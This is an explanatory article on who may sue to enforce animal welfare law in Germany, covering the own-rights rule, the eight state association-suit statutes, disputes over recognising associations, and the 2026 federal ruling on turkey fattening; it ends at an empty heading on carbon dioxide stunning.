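# Legal standing to enforce animal welfare law on behalf of animals

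## Why animal welfare duties often have no one to enforce them

Animal welfare law sets out how people must treat the animals in their care, including how much room a pig needs, when a laboratory may experiment on a monkey, and which acts count as cruelty. Each of these rules places a duty on a person or a public body, but only someone with standing can go to court over a breach. Standing is a claimant's entitlement to have a court decide a particular complaint, and courts usually grant it to people who can point to a right or interest of their own. Animals cannot complain, and the people who want to complain for them have usually not been harmed themselves. A valid duty may therefore have nobody outside government who can enforce it.

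A hypothetical farmer in Germany keeps 900 pigs in pens so crowded that the animals cannot all lie down at once, which breaks the housing rules. A passer-by photographs the pens and sends the pictures to the local veterinary office, which inspects farms and can order changes. The office does nothing. In this example, the breach is beyond doubt, and the farm is in a German state with no special statute on who may sue over animal welfare.

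### Which court, and what it asks first

The dispute could in principle go to an administrative, criminal or civil court. In administrative proceedings, someone asks a court to review what an authority did or failed to do, so the defendant would be the veterinary office. In criminal proceedings, the state prosecutes the farmer, who may be fined, imprisoned or acquitted. In civil proceedings, one private party sues another, typically over a contract, property or an injury, and the court can award compensation or order the defendant to stop.

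Any court first decides whether a case is admissible, which includes whether the person suing has standing. If the case is admissible, the court then considers the merits, meaning whether someone broke the law. Verniers, in *The impact of including animals in the constitution*, describes a suit against goose pulling, a traditional custom in North Rhine-Westphalia that uses killed geese. The court found the complaint admissible because a state law then in force allowed animal welfare organisations to sue. It rejected the complaint on the merits because the killing could not be banned as long as people ate the geese afterwards. A suit over the 900 pigs by someone without standing would fail at the admissibility stage, so the judge would never consider the evidence, even though it is excellent.

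### Who could complain about the pigs

Pigs cannot sue on their own behalf, because German administrative courts accept humans and associations that can hold rights as parties, but not animals. Aiwanger (2026) explains in *Animal Rights Law*, a course for law students, that the administrative court in Hamburg rejected a suit in the name of the seals of the North Sea for this reason in 1988.

The farmer could sue but has no reason to. The farmer would have a reason if the office had ordered bigger pens. Such an order would restrict the farmer's own property and business, so the farmer could bring a rescissory action (*Anfechtungsklage*), which asks the court to cancel an official decision. The farmer could also seek interim relief, a temporary court order that holds until the court decides the main case. Aiwanger has students work through an example adapted from a 2019 decision in Münster,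 in which a farmer contests a veterinary office's order to let 24 tethered cows outside for at least two hours a day in summer. The court examines how the cows live and rules against the farmer on the merits.

*The Nature and Effects of Constitutional State Objectives* (Haupt, 2010) explains that German procedure ties standing to a violation of the claimant's individual right. A neighbour downwind of a pig farm may have a case about the smell, since odour rules exist partly to protect people who live nearby. Rules on pen size do not serve that purpose, so a court hearing the odour case has no reason to consider whether the pigs have room to lie down. A competitor who pays for roomier pens and loses sales to the farm faces a similar problem. The competitor may have a civil claim if the farm advertises its pork falsely, but to make the veterinary office act, the competitor would have to show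 that the housing rules protect competitors, whereas the stated purpose of the German Animal Protection Act is to protect the lives and well-being of animals.

In Germany, a charity with photographs of overcrowded pigs might want to bring a mandatory action (*Verpflichtungsklage*), which asks the court to order an authority to act. The charity lacks standing, however much it knows about pigs, because the crowding violates none of its own rights. Haupt concludes that without a special statute, neither individuals nor groups can sue over an official act that breaches animal protection law, or over an authority's failure to apply it. The charity can still publish the photographs, or sit on one of the commissions that advise authorities on animal experiments. Bause, Runge and colleagues (2012), Green members of the Bavarian parliament, objected in *Gesetzentwurf über das Verbandsklagerecht und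 Mitwirkungsrecht für Tierschutzvereine* that the commissions only advise and that publicity guarantees no change. Their bill did not become law.

That leaves the prosecutor, who acts for the state and does not have to show that their own rights were violated. Anyone may report the farm. German criminal law covers killing a vertebrate without good reason, causing it considerable pain or suffering out of cruelty, and causing it severe pain or suffering that lasts or recurs. Intensive farming is not exempt, and Aiwanger notes that officials with a duty to act can commit these offences by omission, so veterinary officials could be prosecuted too. But criminal law does not cover less serious breaches. Bause and colleagues point out that the general duty to house animals in keeping with their natural behaviour carries no criminal penalty. Only the administrative courts can review compliance with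 that duty, and the charity cannot bring a case there.

### Duty, right, personhood and standing

Arguments about animals in court often go wrong because people use the word "rights" for four different things. A duty about animals is a requirement on someone, here the farmer's obligation to give the pigs room. If the pigs held a right, the farmer would owe this obligation to the pigs themselves. Legal personhood is the status of an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name, as humans and companies do. Standing is a particular claimant's entitlement to bring a particular complaint to court. Any of these can be present while others are missing.

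Most courts take the view that animal welfare duties ordinarily come without corresponding rights. Since 2002 the German constitution has obliged the state to protect animals, but Verniers stresses that this gives no individual an enforceable right. An Oregon appeal court applied the same reasoning to private owners in *Justice v. Vercher*. A woman had let her horse starve to 300 pounds below a healthy weight, and the horse's rescuer sued her in the horse's name. Writing for the court, Ortega (2022) held that the duty to provide minimum care limits what owners may do with their property but gives the animal no rights.

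The legal scholar Stucki (2020), in *Towards a Theory of Legal Animal Rights*, argues instead that modern welfare laws give animals rights even if no statute mentions any. She relies on the interest theory of rights, on which someone has a right when their interest is a sufficient reason for placing a duty on somebody else. Not every duty that benefits someone meets this test. A rule against beating horses in the street might exist only to spare passers-by the sight, in which case the duty would concern horses without being owed to them. Modern welfare laws, however, protect animals for their own sake, so the animals' interests are the reason for the duties and the duties are owed to them.

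Ortega accepted that Oregon's legislature meant to spare animals needless suffering, and that they can feel pain and fear. Ortega and Stucki therefore largely agree on what the statutes are for, but disagree about whether a protective purpose is enough to create a right or whether a lawmaker must first give animals the legal capacity to hold one. Stucki concedes that her implied rights remain mostly theoretical until a court recognises them, as India's Supreme Court did in 2014. For the 900 pigs, it makes no practical difference who is correct. Some theorists would say that this settles the matter. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, whom Aiwanger discusses, reserved "right" in its technical sense for the power to enforce a duty by lawsuit.

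A legal person can also lack standing, like the charity in the example, which cannot sue. Recognizing an animal as a legal person also leaves open which rights it has. In 2019 the High Court of Punjab and Haryana, in India, declared the entire animal kingdom to be legal entities, but Aiwanger finds the scope of the resulting rights unclear because the court's language was so broad. An animal can also benefit from an enforceable arrangement while remaining property. Every US state allows a trust for a living animal, with a human enforcer who can take the trustee to court. The Oregon horse had such a trust, even though the judges held that the horse was not a legal person.

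A person or association can have standing to enforce animal welfare law without animals having rights or legal personhood. Ortega left open the possibility that the legislature could let a person sue on an animal's behalf for specified damages. Some German states have instead created associational standing, a statutory right for an association to sue over a breach of law that injures neither it nor its members, without changing the animals' legal status.

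### The asymmetry argument

For critics of the ordinary rules, the pig farm is an instance of something systematic. Bause and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument, and it runs roughly like this:

1. An authority that supervises animal keeping can err in two directions. It can demand more of the keeper than the law permits, or less than the law requires.
2. A court corrects only the errors that someone with standing brings to it.
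3. Too much protection infringes the keeper's own rights. The keeper can sue, in Germany through as many as three levels of court, and may claim compensation on top.
4. Too little protection infringes no human's rights, and the animals cannot sue.
5. Officials know all this. Refusing a permit may bring them years of litigation, while granting it brings none.

The first four steps imply that courts will cut back decisions that are too strict but leave in place those that are too lax. The fifth implies that officials will tend to make lax decisions before any court is involved.

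A dispute over brain research on macaques in Bremen illustrates the third step. In 2008 the licensing authority refused to renew a researcher's permit because it judged the burden on the monkeys too heavy for the expected benefit. Verniers follows the case to the Federal Administrative Court, where the authority lost in 2014. The experiments had run on official permits since 1998, and until Bremen gave associations a right to sue in 2007, nobody could have challenged those permits in court as too generous.

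In many areas of public law, people can challenge enforcement that is too strict, but no one can challenge enforcement that is too lax. For example, a taxpayer can contest a bill that is too high, but a neighbour can't contest one that is too low. A government that undertaxes loses money, so it has a reason to correct the mistake, whereas a veterinary office loses nothing when pigs are short of space. Environmental law is a closer comparison, and Haupt argues that the case for letting groups sue is stronger for animals. If an authority ignores pollution rules, someone may fall ill and have standing to sue, but if it ignores welfare rules, there may be no such person.

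The argument establishes the direction of error but is much weaker on its size. Keepers who sue often lose, as the cattle farmer did, and their suits can produce law that favours animals. When a hatchery contested an order to stop killing male chicks, the Federal Administrative Court held in 2019 that the chicks' interests outweighed the saving in production costs, though it gave producers time to adapt. The case reached the court only because a veterinary office had acted first. The fifth step, about what officials anticipate, rests mostly on inference. Haupt reports that authorities have had to be more careful since conservation groups gained the right to sue, but she relies on the judgement of legal writers and does not count decisions before and after the change.

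### Whether public authorities fill the gap

Defenders of the ordinary rules reply that the state already represents animals. They argue that veterinary offices, prosecutors and ministries represent the public interest in animal welfare, answer to elected governments, and can weigh one farm against another in a way that a charity with a single grievance cannot. North Rhine-Westphalia's government made this argument when it let the state's association law expire at the end of 2018, adding that groups had brought only seven cases and that authorities and associations could settle their disagreements amicably. Verniers finds this ironic because opponents of the law had originally warned of an avalanche of lawsuits. The low number of cases could mean that the authorities were doing well, but it could equally mean that suing was difficult or that the threat of a suit was enough.

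Examples support this reply. Oregon prosecuted the horse's owner, who pleaded guilty and agreed to repay the cost of care up to July 2017; the failed lawsuit was about later costs and the horse's suffering. In Germany, a state government can ask the Federal Constitutional Court to review a regulation, and North Rhine-Westphalia used that power to overturn the national rules on battery cages for hens in 1999. However, that procedure only reviews regulations, so it cannot be used against a farm that breaks them.

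The reply holds in general only if several conditions are met. The veterinary office has to learn of breaches, which takes frequent, unannounced inspections. It needs enough vets and lawyers to act against a farm that resists, and enough independence from the local industry to be willing to do so. It has to interpret vague terms such as "good reason" correctly, because nobody will appeal if it is too lenient. If it fails at any of this, another public body has to notice and overrule it. Aiwanger describes current enforcement as falling short on most of these points, with few inspections, most of them announced in advance, too little money and expertise, long-standing relationships with the industry, and political influence. Aiwanger gives no figures for these problems and adds that enforcement differs between regions and kinds of animal, so the reply may well hold in some districts and fail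 in others.

### Four questions for any form of standing

Proposals to close the enforcement gap can look alike but do very different things. Four questions distinguish them, and the failed Bavarian bill of Bause and colleagues shows how much each answer matters.

- Who may bring the case? Under the bill, only associations that the state had recognised, which required at least five years of work for animals and a membership open to anyone who shared their aims.
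- Against whom? The authorities. The bill gave associations no claim against a farmer or a laboratory.
- Over which duties? Breaches of animal protection law in certain permits, and in orders that a veterinary office had issued or failed to issue. The 900 pigs would have been covered.
- For what remedy? Over the pigs, an association could have asked for an order that the office act. Over animal experiments it could have brought only a declaratory action (*Feststellungsklage*), which asks the court to state that something was unlawful, and only if at least two members of the advisory commission had opposed the experiment.

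## The right of recognised associations to sue in German states

The failed Bavarian bill sought an exception to section 42(2) of the federal Code of Administrative Court Procedure (*Verwaltungsgerichtsordnung*). Unless a statute provides otherwise, that section allows a rescissory or mandatory action only if the claimant asserts that an authority's decision, refusal or inaction violates the claimant's own rights. Eight of Germany's sixteen states have passed statutes that provide otherwise for animal welfare. These allow certain associations to sue a veterinary office over animals that the associations neither own nor keep.

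### The own-rights rule and Article 20a

Under section 42(2), a claimant can rely only on a rule that is *drittschützend*, meaning that its purpose is at least partly to protect people in the claimant's position. The Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung des Verbandsklagerechts für Tierschutzvereine* (2004), a bill that the government of Schleswig-Holstein put before the chamber in which the state governments vote on federal law, describes this test. Rules on pen size, unlike the odour rules, fail it because German courts consider that they serve only the public interest. A similar requirement applies to anyone who asks an administrative court to strike down a regulation.

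A charity cannot rely on Article 20a of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, to satisfy section 42(2). The article obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, and in 2002 parliament added the words "and the animals". According to the official reasons for the amendment, animals need protection from keeping that does not suit their species, avoidable suffering, and the destruction of their habitats. The article binds lawmakers, authorities and courts, but it is a state objective (*Staatszielbestimmung*), a goal that the state must pursue without owing it to any particular person.

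Schleswig-Holstein's government thought that Article 20a demanded more from lawmakers. It reasoned that a duty to give animals effective protection includes a duty to provide procedures for checking whether that protection works, and that letting associations sue is such a procedure. But even if lawmakers must provide some procedure, it does not follow that they must provide this one. The government conceded that lawmakers have wide discretion over how to pursue the goal, then added that they must use the most effective means, which would leave them very little discretion. Kerstensteiner (2024), in *Tiere vor Gericht?*, a doctoral thesis on the enforcement of animal protection law, concludes that the federation has no duty to introduce association suits. On that view, Article 20a is a good reason to pass such a law, but nobody can use it to compel lawmakers to do so.

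### How an association suit differs from a class action

Associational standing lets an association sue in its own name without showing that it has lost anything. The association must show that the alleged breach concerns the aims set out in its articles.

In a class action, by contrast, people have claims of their own. Since 2023, German consumer associations have been able to bring a redress action, in which a court can order a company to pay the consumers it has wronged. Disability law has a different arrangement, easily confused with associational standing, in which an association may sue in place of a disabled person with that person's consent. The association must then prove that someone violated that person's rights. In the case of the 900 pigs, there is no one who holds a claim or could consent to the association's suit.

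*Tierschutzrechtliche Verbandsklage* (2019), a leaflet by the Deutscher Tierschutzbund, Germany's main federation of animal welfare societies, describes the association suit as a form of popular action (*Popularklage*), which would let any citizen sue over a breach of law. The two are alike in that the plaintiff need not have suffered an injury of its own, but the leaflet also explains that only associations approved by the state may bring an association suit, and there are few of these.

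Lawyers do not fully agree on whose interests these suits enforce. *Das bundesrechtliche Verbandsklagerecht* (2025), an overview by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), describes animal welfare associations as suing on behalf of the animals, whereas environmental groups sue altruistically to have the law obeyed. Schleswig-Holstein's government copied the animal welfare suit from nature conservation law and called it altruistic too. The wording of the statutes fits the altruistic description better. Under Bremen's statute, for instance, the case depends on whether an authority's act or omission breached an animal protection rule, and the statute never mentions rights of animals. A court can therefore decide such a case without settling whether animals already have implied rights, as Stucki thinks, or have none, as some judges think.

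### The eight statutes

The table gives the statutes and permitted actions as the research service listed them in February 2025. The last column gives the number of approved organisations listed in *Übersicht über die Regelungen zum Verbandsklagerecht auf Länderebene* (2023), an overview by the Bund gegen Missbrauch der Tiere, an animal welfare association that itself has the right to sue in one state. In states where the table shows all three actions, associations can bring only a declaratory action against permits for animal experiments.

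| State | Statute | Year | Actions allowed | Recognised organisations, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bremen | TSVbklG | 2007, amended 2021 | Rescissory, mandatory, declaratory | 2 |
| Hamburg | HmbTierSchVKG | 2013 | Declaratory only | 1 |
| Saarland | TSVKG | 2013 | Rescissory, mandatory, declaratory | 6 |
| Rhineland-Palatinate | TierSchLMVG | 2014 | Rescissory, mandatory, declaratory | 4 |
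| Schleswig-Holstein | TierSchVKG SH | 2015 | Rescissory, mandatory, declaratory | 1 |
| Baden-Württemberg | TierSchMVG | 2015 | Rescissory, mandatory, declaratory | 3 |
| Lower Saxony | TierSchMKG NI | 2017 | Declaratory only | 1 |
| Berlin | BlnTSVKG | 2020 | Rescissory, mandatory, declaratory | 7 |

Bremen has allowed all three types of action since September 2021, when the *Gesetz zur Änderung des Gesetzes über das Verbandsklagerecht für Tierschutzvereine* added two more types of action to the declaratory action (Gesetzblatt der Freien Hansestadt Bremen, 2021). Many lists, including the 2023 overview, still show only the declaratory action there. Associations were still using the state statutes in 2026. Menschen für Tierrechte (2026), a national animal rights association, reported two prominent suits, one over turkeys in Baden-Württemberg and one over the stunning of pigs with carbon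 dioxide in Lower Saxony.

The effect of the right to sue also depends on which organisations a state has approved. In Hamburg, Lower Saxony and Schleswig-Holstein, only one organisation had the right, so a breach reached court only if that organisation had the money and the interest to sue. Some approved bodies were not campaigning groups, such as the association of pedigree poultry breeders in Rhineland-Palatinate and the chamber of veterinary surgeons in Saarland. Berlin had gone furthest in approving campaigning groups, and its seven organisations included PETA and a doctors' group opposed to animal experiments.

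### What turns on the type of action

If the 900 pigs live in Saarland and the veterinary office has refused to intervene, a recognised association can bring a mandatory action. If it wins, the court will order the office to act. In Hamburg, the same association with the same photographs could obtain only a judgment that the office's inaction was unlawful. That judgment would not itself get the pigs more room, but according to the Deutscher Tierschutzbund, the authority is then supposed to take it into account in future decisions.

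A rescissory action, by contrast, is for cases in which the authority has acted but its decision was too generous. The Bremische Bürgerschaft's *Verbandsklagerecht im Tierschutz um Anfechtungs- und Verpflichtungsklage erweitern* (2021), the proposal by three governing parties that led to Bremen's amendment, sets out the procedure. An association normally has to file an objection (*Widerspruch*) with the administration before going to court. Both the objection and the later court action have suspensive effect, so the permit holder generally cannot use the permit until the dispute is over. The authority can lift the suspension if the public interest or a participant's overriding interest requires it. Associations can also ask the court for interim relief.

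This is the most threatening part of the system for someone planning a barn, because even a suit that eventually fails can delay construction. It also lets an association try to stop a barn from being built, rather than get a judgment after the barn has been full of animals for years.

In the talk *Möglichkeiten des Verbandsklagerechts für Tierschutzorganisationen*, Maisack (2015), a lawyer in the office of Baden-Württemberg's animal welfare commissioner, gives two reasons to seek a declaratory judgment. Once a court has found a permit unlawful, the authority can no longer issue comparable permits, and it comes under pressure to withdraw or improve the existing one. The first effect could be large if many permits raise the same legal question. The second depends on how the authority responds after defending the permit in court.

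In all eight states, associations can challenge animal experiments only through a declaratory action, so they cannot halt an experiment by filing a suit. The scientific community had objected most strongly to such a suspensive effect. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Verbandsklage im Tierschutzrecht* (2016), an earlier overview from the same research service, reports that opponents warned of associations using lawsuits tactically to delay research. Maisack calls the special treatment of experiments in Baden-Württemberg a political compromise with the scientists. Bremen's governing parties kept the restriction when they widened the right in 2021, and wrote that the freedom of research remained untouched. Because a suit does not halt the experiment, a court may find it unlawful after the animals are dead.

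An association also cannot use any of the three actions to challenge a decision that an authority took because of a court ruling, or one that a court has already confirmed as lawful. In the Bremen macaque dispute, for example, the researcher won in court. Under the current rule, an association could not challenge a permit issued to comply with such a judgment, even though no association had been a claimant in the case.

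### Baden-Württemberg's statute, step by step

Baden-Württemberg's parliament passed its statute in May 2015, modelling it closely on North Rhine-Westphalia's statute at the time. Maisack explained the new statute to the state's animal welfare societies three days later.

In Baden-Württemberg, an organisation first needs recognition from the ministry responsible for agriculture and consumer protection. It must be an association or foundation with legal capacity, and its articles must make animal welfare its main and lasting purpose. It must have its seat in the state and operate throughout it. It must also have charitable status and have existed and worked for animals for at least five years. Anyone who supports its aims must be able to join with full voting rights. The ministry also considers its past work, membership and resources to judge whether it would carry out its role properly, and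 the organisation must promise to follow the statute's data protection rules.

The research service found in 2016 that the states with such laws used largely the same criteria for recognising associations. These criteria favour large organisations. According to the Deutscher Tierschutzbund, the organisations that meet them are usually its own state branches and the federation itself. A village animal shelter would have to persuade a recognised organisation to take up a case about a pig farm, even if the shelter knew the farm better than anyone.

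The recognised organisations must set up a joint office to receive official notices for them all, so that the authorities don't have to write to each one separately. The authorities inform this office of planned state regulations and pending permits without being asked. The organisations can comment on many permits before the authority decides, such as those for slaughter without stunning or the removal of parts of animals' bodies. They can also see the parts of the files that directly concern animal welfare.

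Permits for new farm buildings fall under the statute only if the farm is commercial and large. Maisack lists the thresholds, which come from the law on environmental impact assessments:

- 15,000 places for laying hens or turkeys, and 30,000 for broiler chickens
- 1,500 places for fattening pigs, and 560 for sows
- 600 places for cattle, and 500 for calves

Above these sizes, the joint office learns of the application when the procedure starts, and the organisations have four weeks to object. If the authority grants the permit anyway, the organisations have one month to file a formal objection. If the administration rejects it, they have another month to bring a rescissory action. An organisation that misses the four-week deadline cannot raise its objection later in court.

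The farm in the example has 900 pigs, too few for any of this. An organisation could not have challenged its building permit. It can still go to court over the crowding, because the route for a veterinary office's failure to act has no minimum size:

1. The organisation reports the farm to the veterinary office, as anyone can.
2. If nothing useful happens, the joint office asks how the case stands. The veterinary office has two weeks to reply.
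3. Within four weeks, the organisation applies for a particular measure, such as an order to keep fewer pigs in each pen, and gives its reasons in as much detail as it can.
4. If the veterinary office refuses, the organisation has one month to object to the regional authority above it. If that authority sides with the office, the organisation has one more month to bring a mandatory action.
5. If the veterinary office does not respond to the application at all, the organisation may sue without filing an objection, but no earlier than three months after it applied.

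For animal experiments, however, the organisations have no say until the authority has granted the permit. The joint office then receives a copy, and the organisations have four weeks to raise objections. After that, they can bring a declaratory action limited to the objections they raised in time.

The deadlines are difficult for organisations with small staffs. Maisack expected the joint office to receive a large number of notices and advised each organisation to have someone, preferably a lawyer, who could pick out the few worth contesting. He also advised suing only where the breach was obvious and a judgment would influence similar cases. This is sensible for an organisation with limited money, but it means that an ordinary breach on a typical farm is unlikely to reach a judge, even in a state with one of the stronger statutes.

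Bremen's amended law covers any act or omission by authorities of the state or its cities that breaches animal protection law, rather than a list of particular decisions. It also lets associations rely on Article 20a itself, on the animal protection clause in the state constitution and on directly applicable EU rules. Berlin's statute likewise covers breaches of constitutional provisions and EU rules, according to *Berlin Animal Welfare Association Law (BlnTSVKG)*, an entry in FAOLEX, the United Nations food agency's database of legislation. Article 20a does not itself give anyone standing, but a state statute can let associations enforce it. In Bremen the time for comments is shorter, at three weeks, though an authority can extend it by up to three more in justified cases. If an authority never notifies the association of a decision, the association has a year from when it knew or could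 have known of it. An association that repeatedly and seriously misuses the information it receives can lose its recognition.

### Disputes over recognition

Associations have reason to contest decisions about their recognition because their right to sue depends on it. Section 42(2) does not prevent them from doing so in court, since they are asserting a right of their own. In 2018, after one such dispute, Baden-Württemberg's government proposed changing the rules. The Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Gesetz zur Einführung des Gesetzes zur Ausführung des Tiergesundheitsgesetzes* (2018), a bill mostly about animal diseases, included a provision allowing the ministry to set a minimum number of full members as evidence that an organisation works across the whole state, and to ask for proof of the professional qualifications of members and staff. The government presented this as a clarification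 of what the law had always meant. A membership threshold can, however, exclude an organisation with many donors and few voting members, regardless of its expertise.

A later dispute concerned the Bund gegen Missbrauch der Tiere, which was already recognised in Baden-Württemberg but has its seat in Cologne and only a branch office in the state. The statute requires a seat in the state, but a ministerial regulation treats a permanent regional office as enough. The association sued to make the state ban a certain kind of calf transport, and the case raised the question of whether it should have been recognised. In December 2022 the administrative court in Sigmaringen found that the ministry had no power to relax the seat requirement by regulation. The court still treated the association as entitled to sue, because the decision to recognise it had become final and bound the courts whether or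 not it was lawful.

The state's higher administrative court agreed in August 2024 that the recognition was binding, but did not decide whether the regulation was valid. The recognition would have been void only if it contained an error that was both especially serious and obvious, and any error was at least not obvious.

In the motion *Mitwirkungs- und Verbandsklagerecht von Tierschutzverbänden* (Heitlinger, Rülke and colleagues, 2025), liberal members of the state parliament asked whether the government would now withdraw the recognition. The ministry answered in April 2025 that it had not done so and saw no immediate need to change the regulation, since the first court's view of the regulation did not bind other courts. The association therefore kept its standing, along with two organisations based in the state. No other organisation from outside Baden-Württemberg had been able to use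 the relaxed rule, and any that tried would risk another court agreeing with the Sigmaringen court before the new recognition became final.

Leaving these decisions to the ministry responsible for animal welfare is awkward, because it decides who may sue the veterinary offices that work under it. Detailed criteria and the possibility of challenging its decisions in court limit the problem but don't remove it, particularly where the ministry also writes the regulation that spells out the criteria.

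### Why North Rhine-Westphalia's law ended

North Rhine-Westphalia's 2013 law allowed all three types of action, and seven organisations were recognised under it by 2015. The law had a time limit, and a new government decided not to extend it beyond the end of 2018, arguing that groups had brought few cases and could settle matters with the authorities. No court had struck the law down. It lapsed because it was not renewed, so opponents did not have to repeal it, as they would have had to do with a permanent statute.

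An opinion submitted to the Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen, the state's parliament, had also raised the constitutional objection that the state had no power to pass the law. Court procedure and animal protection are matters of concurrent legislation, so states may legislate on them only as far as the federation has not used its own power. The opinion objected to the right to sue without an injury, the consultation rights and the declaratory action against animal experiments.

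If this argument were right, it would threaten all eight surviving statutes. Much depends on what counts as using the power to legislate. The federal legislature has regulated court procedure and animal protection in detail, but it has never regulated association suits for animal welfare and has repeatedly turned down proposals to allow them. Kerstensteiner rejects the reading that this silence deliberately rules out state laws, arguing that refusing to pass a bill is not a use of the power to legislate. Section 42(2) also favours the states, since it expressly leaves room for other statutes. Kerstensteiner still counts the remaining legal uncertainty about state laws among the reasons for a federal one.

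### The federal attempts

The Greens had introduced a federal bill in 1997, before Article 20a mentioned animals. Schleswig-Holstein's bill of February 2004 was the first serious attempt to build on the article's new wording about animals. It would have added a section to the Animal Protection Act under which the federal ministry recognised associations active in more than one state and the states recognised the others. An association would have needed three years of relevant work, compared with the five that state laws later required.

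The bill covered permits for slaughter without stunning, for trimming birds' beaks, for keeping and breeding certain animals and for animal experiments. It also covered building permits that affected animals, and orders that a veterinary office had issued or failed to issue. It would have let associations bring more than a declaratory action over experiments, something no state now allows. But an association could contest an experiment only if no animal welfare association had already dealt with the application through the advisory commission, so the right might have been narrow in practice.

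Schleswig-Holstein's government responded to fears of a flood of lawsuits by pointing out that conservation groups already had a right to sue and used it sparingly. It also argued that courts would finally settle the meaning of vague terms in the Animal Protection Act, because they would hear from both sides. The initiative failed the same year. A 2013 motion by the Social Democrats in the federal parliament had also failed by the time Schleswig-Holstein passed its own law in 2015.

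As of February 2025, animal welfare associations still had no federal right to sue. The law differs from state to state, as the 2004 bill had warned it would without uniform rules. For example, if a company had identical barns on either side of the border between Lower Saxony and North Rhine-Westphalia, two states with many pigs, an association could sue over the veterinary office's handling of the barn in Lower Saxony but not the one in North Rhine-Westphalia. Even in Lower Saxony, the court could only issue a declaration.

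## What German association lawsuits have achieved

On 23 April 2026 the Federal Administrative Court in Leipzig ruled for an animal welfare association that had spent almost nine years trying to get a veterinary office to act against one turkey farm. The court, Germany's highest for administrative law, had never before examined how the Animal Protection Act applies to fattening turkeys. Seven months later the administrative court in Berlin dismissed another association's suit over an experiment on 472 mice, and the experiment had continued throughout the proceedings. These two cases show roughly the range of results an association can achieve under the state statutes.

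### The turkey farm in Schwäbisch Hall

In 2017, when Baden-Württemberg's statute was two years old, the recognised organisation Menschen für Tierrechte Baden-Württemberg went to court over a farm for male turkeys in the district of Schwäbisch Hall. The suit began with allegations of serious breaches at the farm, according to *Stellungnahme zum Putenurteil des VGH* (2024), an analysis by the veterinary animal welfare association TVT. The claimant's national federation, Menschen für Tierrechte, describes birds packed closely together with too little to occupy them, cannibalism, and beaks shortened without anaesthetic. The statute gives associations no claim against a farmer, so the claimant sued the authority, whose veterinary office had not stepped in.

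The administrative court in Stuttgart ruled against the association. Edmund Haferbeck, an adviser to the claimant, says it took almost four years just to settle whether the suit was admissible, and that the higher administrative court in Mannheim had to correct a mistaken view of the law. The statute was supposed to settle admissibility, and its newness probably explains part of the delay. If so, later claimants should reach the merits sooner, although in the later dispute over calf transports, the courts had to consider whether the ministry should ever have recognised the claimant.

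The case was difficult on the merits because Germany has no regulation on how to keep turkeys. Only section 2 of the Animal Protection Act applies, which requires keepers to house an animal in a way that suits its species and needs and lets it behave naturally. In practice, turkey farming followed a set of national benchmarks (*Eckwerte*) for a voluntary agreement, which the turkey producers' own association initiated in 2013 (Felde, 2025). The benchmarks carry no effective penalties, and nobody has revised them since, although their preface provided for a review after five years.

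In March 2024 the Mannheim court found that the usual way of fattening turkeys breaks the law. In the central passage, quoted by the Albert Schweitzer Foundation, an animal welfare group, the court held that turkeys cannot rest and socialise as their species needs to in housing that has hardly any structures or places to retreat to and where they cannot perch, especially at night. It held that this unduly impairs their basic needs. The group's German summary, *Urteil zur Putenmast*, adds that the flocks are too large and the stocking density too high. The court also rejected the benchmarks as a measure of proper housing. Felde reports that it also found that German practice falls short of the European convention on farm animals, which Germany has to follow.

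The case then went to Leipzig. The proceedings there were expected to help answer a question that Gies (2026) quotes in slides on the website of Baden-Württemberg's agriculture ministry: can authorities demand more of turkey farms than they have so far, when no regulation spells out the requirements? If the answer had been no, section 2 would have been nearly unenforceable for turkeys until a federal minister chose to write a regulation, and associations have no federal right to sue for one.

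The court answered that authorities can demand more, within limits. The law firm GvW set out the reasoning for farmers before the court had published its full grounds, in GvW's *Turkey farming following the Federal Administrative Court's ruling* (2026). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Since there is no regulation on turkeys, section 2 applies directly to each farm.
2. Whether housing is "appropriate" depends on a balance between the animals' needs and the keeper's legally protected economic interests.
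3. The benchmarks cannot settle that balance, particularly for rest and social behaviour, because they do not explain where their figures come from or what justifies them.
4. A veterinary office may therefore order improvements. It has to identify which basic needs the housing impairs on the farm in question, give a scientific basis for its view, and explain why the measures it wants are suitable and necessary.

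The court left the veterinary authorities to work out the measures and did not prescribe a stocking density, flock size or type of perch. The claimant won on the law, but the victory was incomplete for the birds. Turkeys live only a few months on such a farm, so none of those whose housing prompted the suit could still have been alive when it ended.

### How far the turkey ruling reaches

Menschen für Tierrechte interprets the judgment as establishing that turkey fattening as practised until now is illegal. GvW calls it a ruling on an individual case that creates no generally binding rules for turkey farming. Both are partly right, because the court decided a dispute about one farm, but the fault it found in the benchmarks is the same wherever farmers use them. A farmer in another state can no longer answer an inspector just by showing that the farm meets the benchmarks. The inspector still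 has to document what is wrong in that barn, and a farm with raised platforms and places to retreat might well pass.

The ruling also seems firmer on some points than on others. Flock size and stocking density appear in the summary of the Mannheim judgment, whereas GvW, in its account of the Leipzig judgment, singles out rest and social behaviour and warns against considering any one figure in isolation. An order to provide somewhere to perch therefore has clearer support than an order to halve the flock. Because the keeper's economic interests are also weighed, a farm may be able to defend some conditions that are bad for the birds if the alternative is very expensive.

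In July 2026 a Christian Democrat in Lower Saxony's parliament asked the state government about the prospects for European rules. The agriculture ministry replied, in the Niedersächsischer Landtag's *Haltungsbedingungen in der Putenmast* (2026), that the judgment obliges turkey keepers and veterinary authorities in Lower Saxony to act immediately, although the farm in the case was in another state. The ministry acknowledged that its vets find this hard without clear requirements, and it planned to revise a state decree so that they all proceed in the same way.

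The Leipzig judges had written that a regulation setting those requirements would make enforcement considerably simpler, but according to the ministry in Lower Saxony, the federal government had started no work on one. Under an earlier federal government, the agriculture ministry had drafted minimum requirements for turkeys and planned to put them into a regulation. *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme zum Eckpunktepapier Mastputen (2022) des BMEL* (Stubenbord and Zinke, 2023), a comment on the draft by the animal welfare commissioners of Baden-Württemberg and Brandenburg, supported that plan. The ministry in Lower Saxony also knew of no proposal at European level, and the livestock strategy presented on 7 July 2026 did not cover turkeys.

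The ministry wrote that authorities could not wait for European rules because the turkeys are being kept now and have a claim (*Anspruch*) now to housing that suits their species. *Anspruch* is the ordinary German word for a legal entitlement that one party holds against another. The ministry was answering a question about farm policy and probably did not intend to take sides on whether welfare duties are owed to animals, but its wording plainly expresses Stucki's view that they are.

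The association's suit has changed how the federal Act applies across Germany, but only half the states let such associations challenge a veterinary office that ignores the ruling.

### Carbon dioxide stunning and other pending suits

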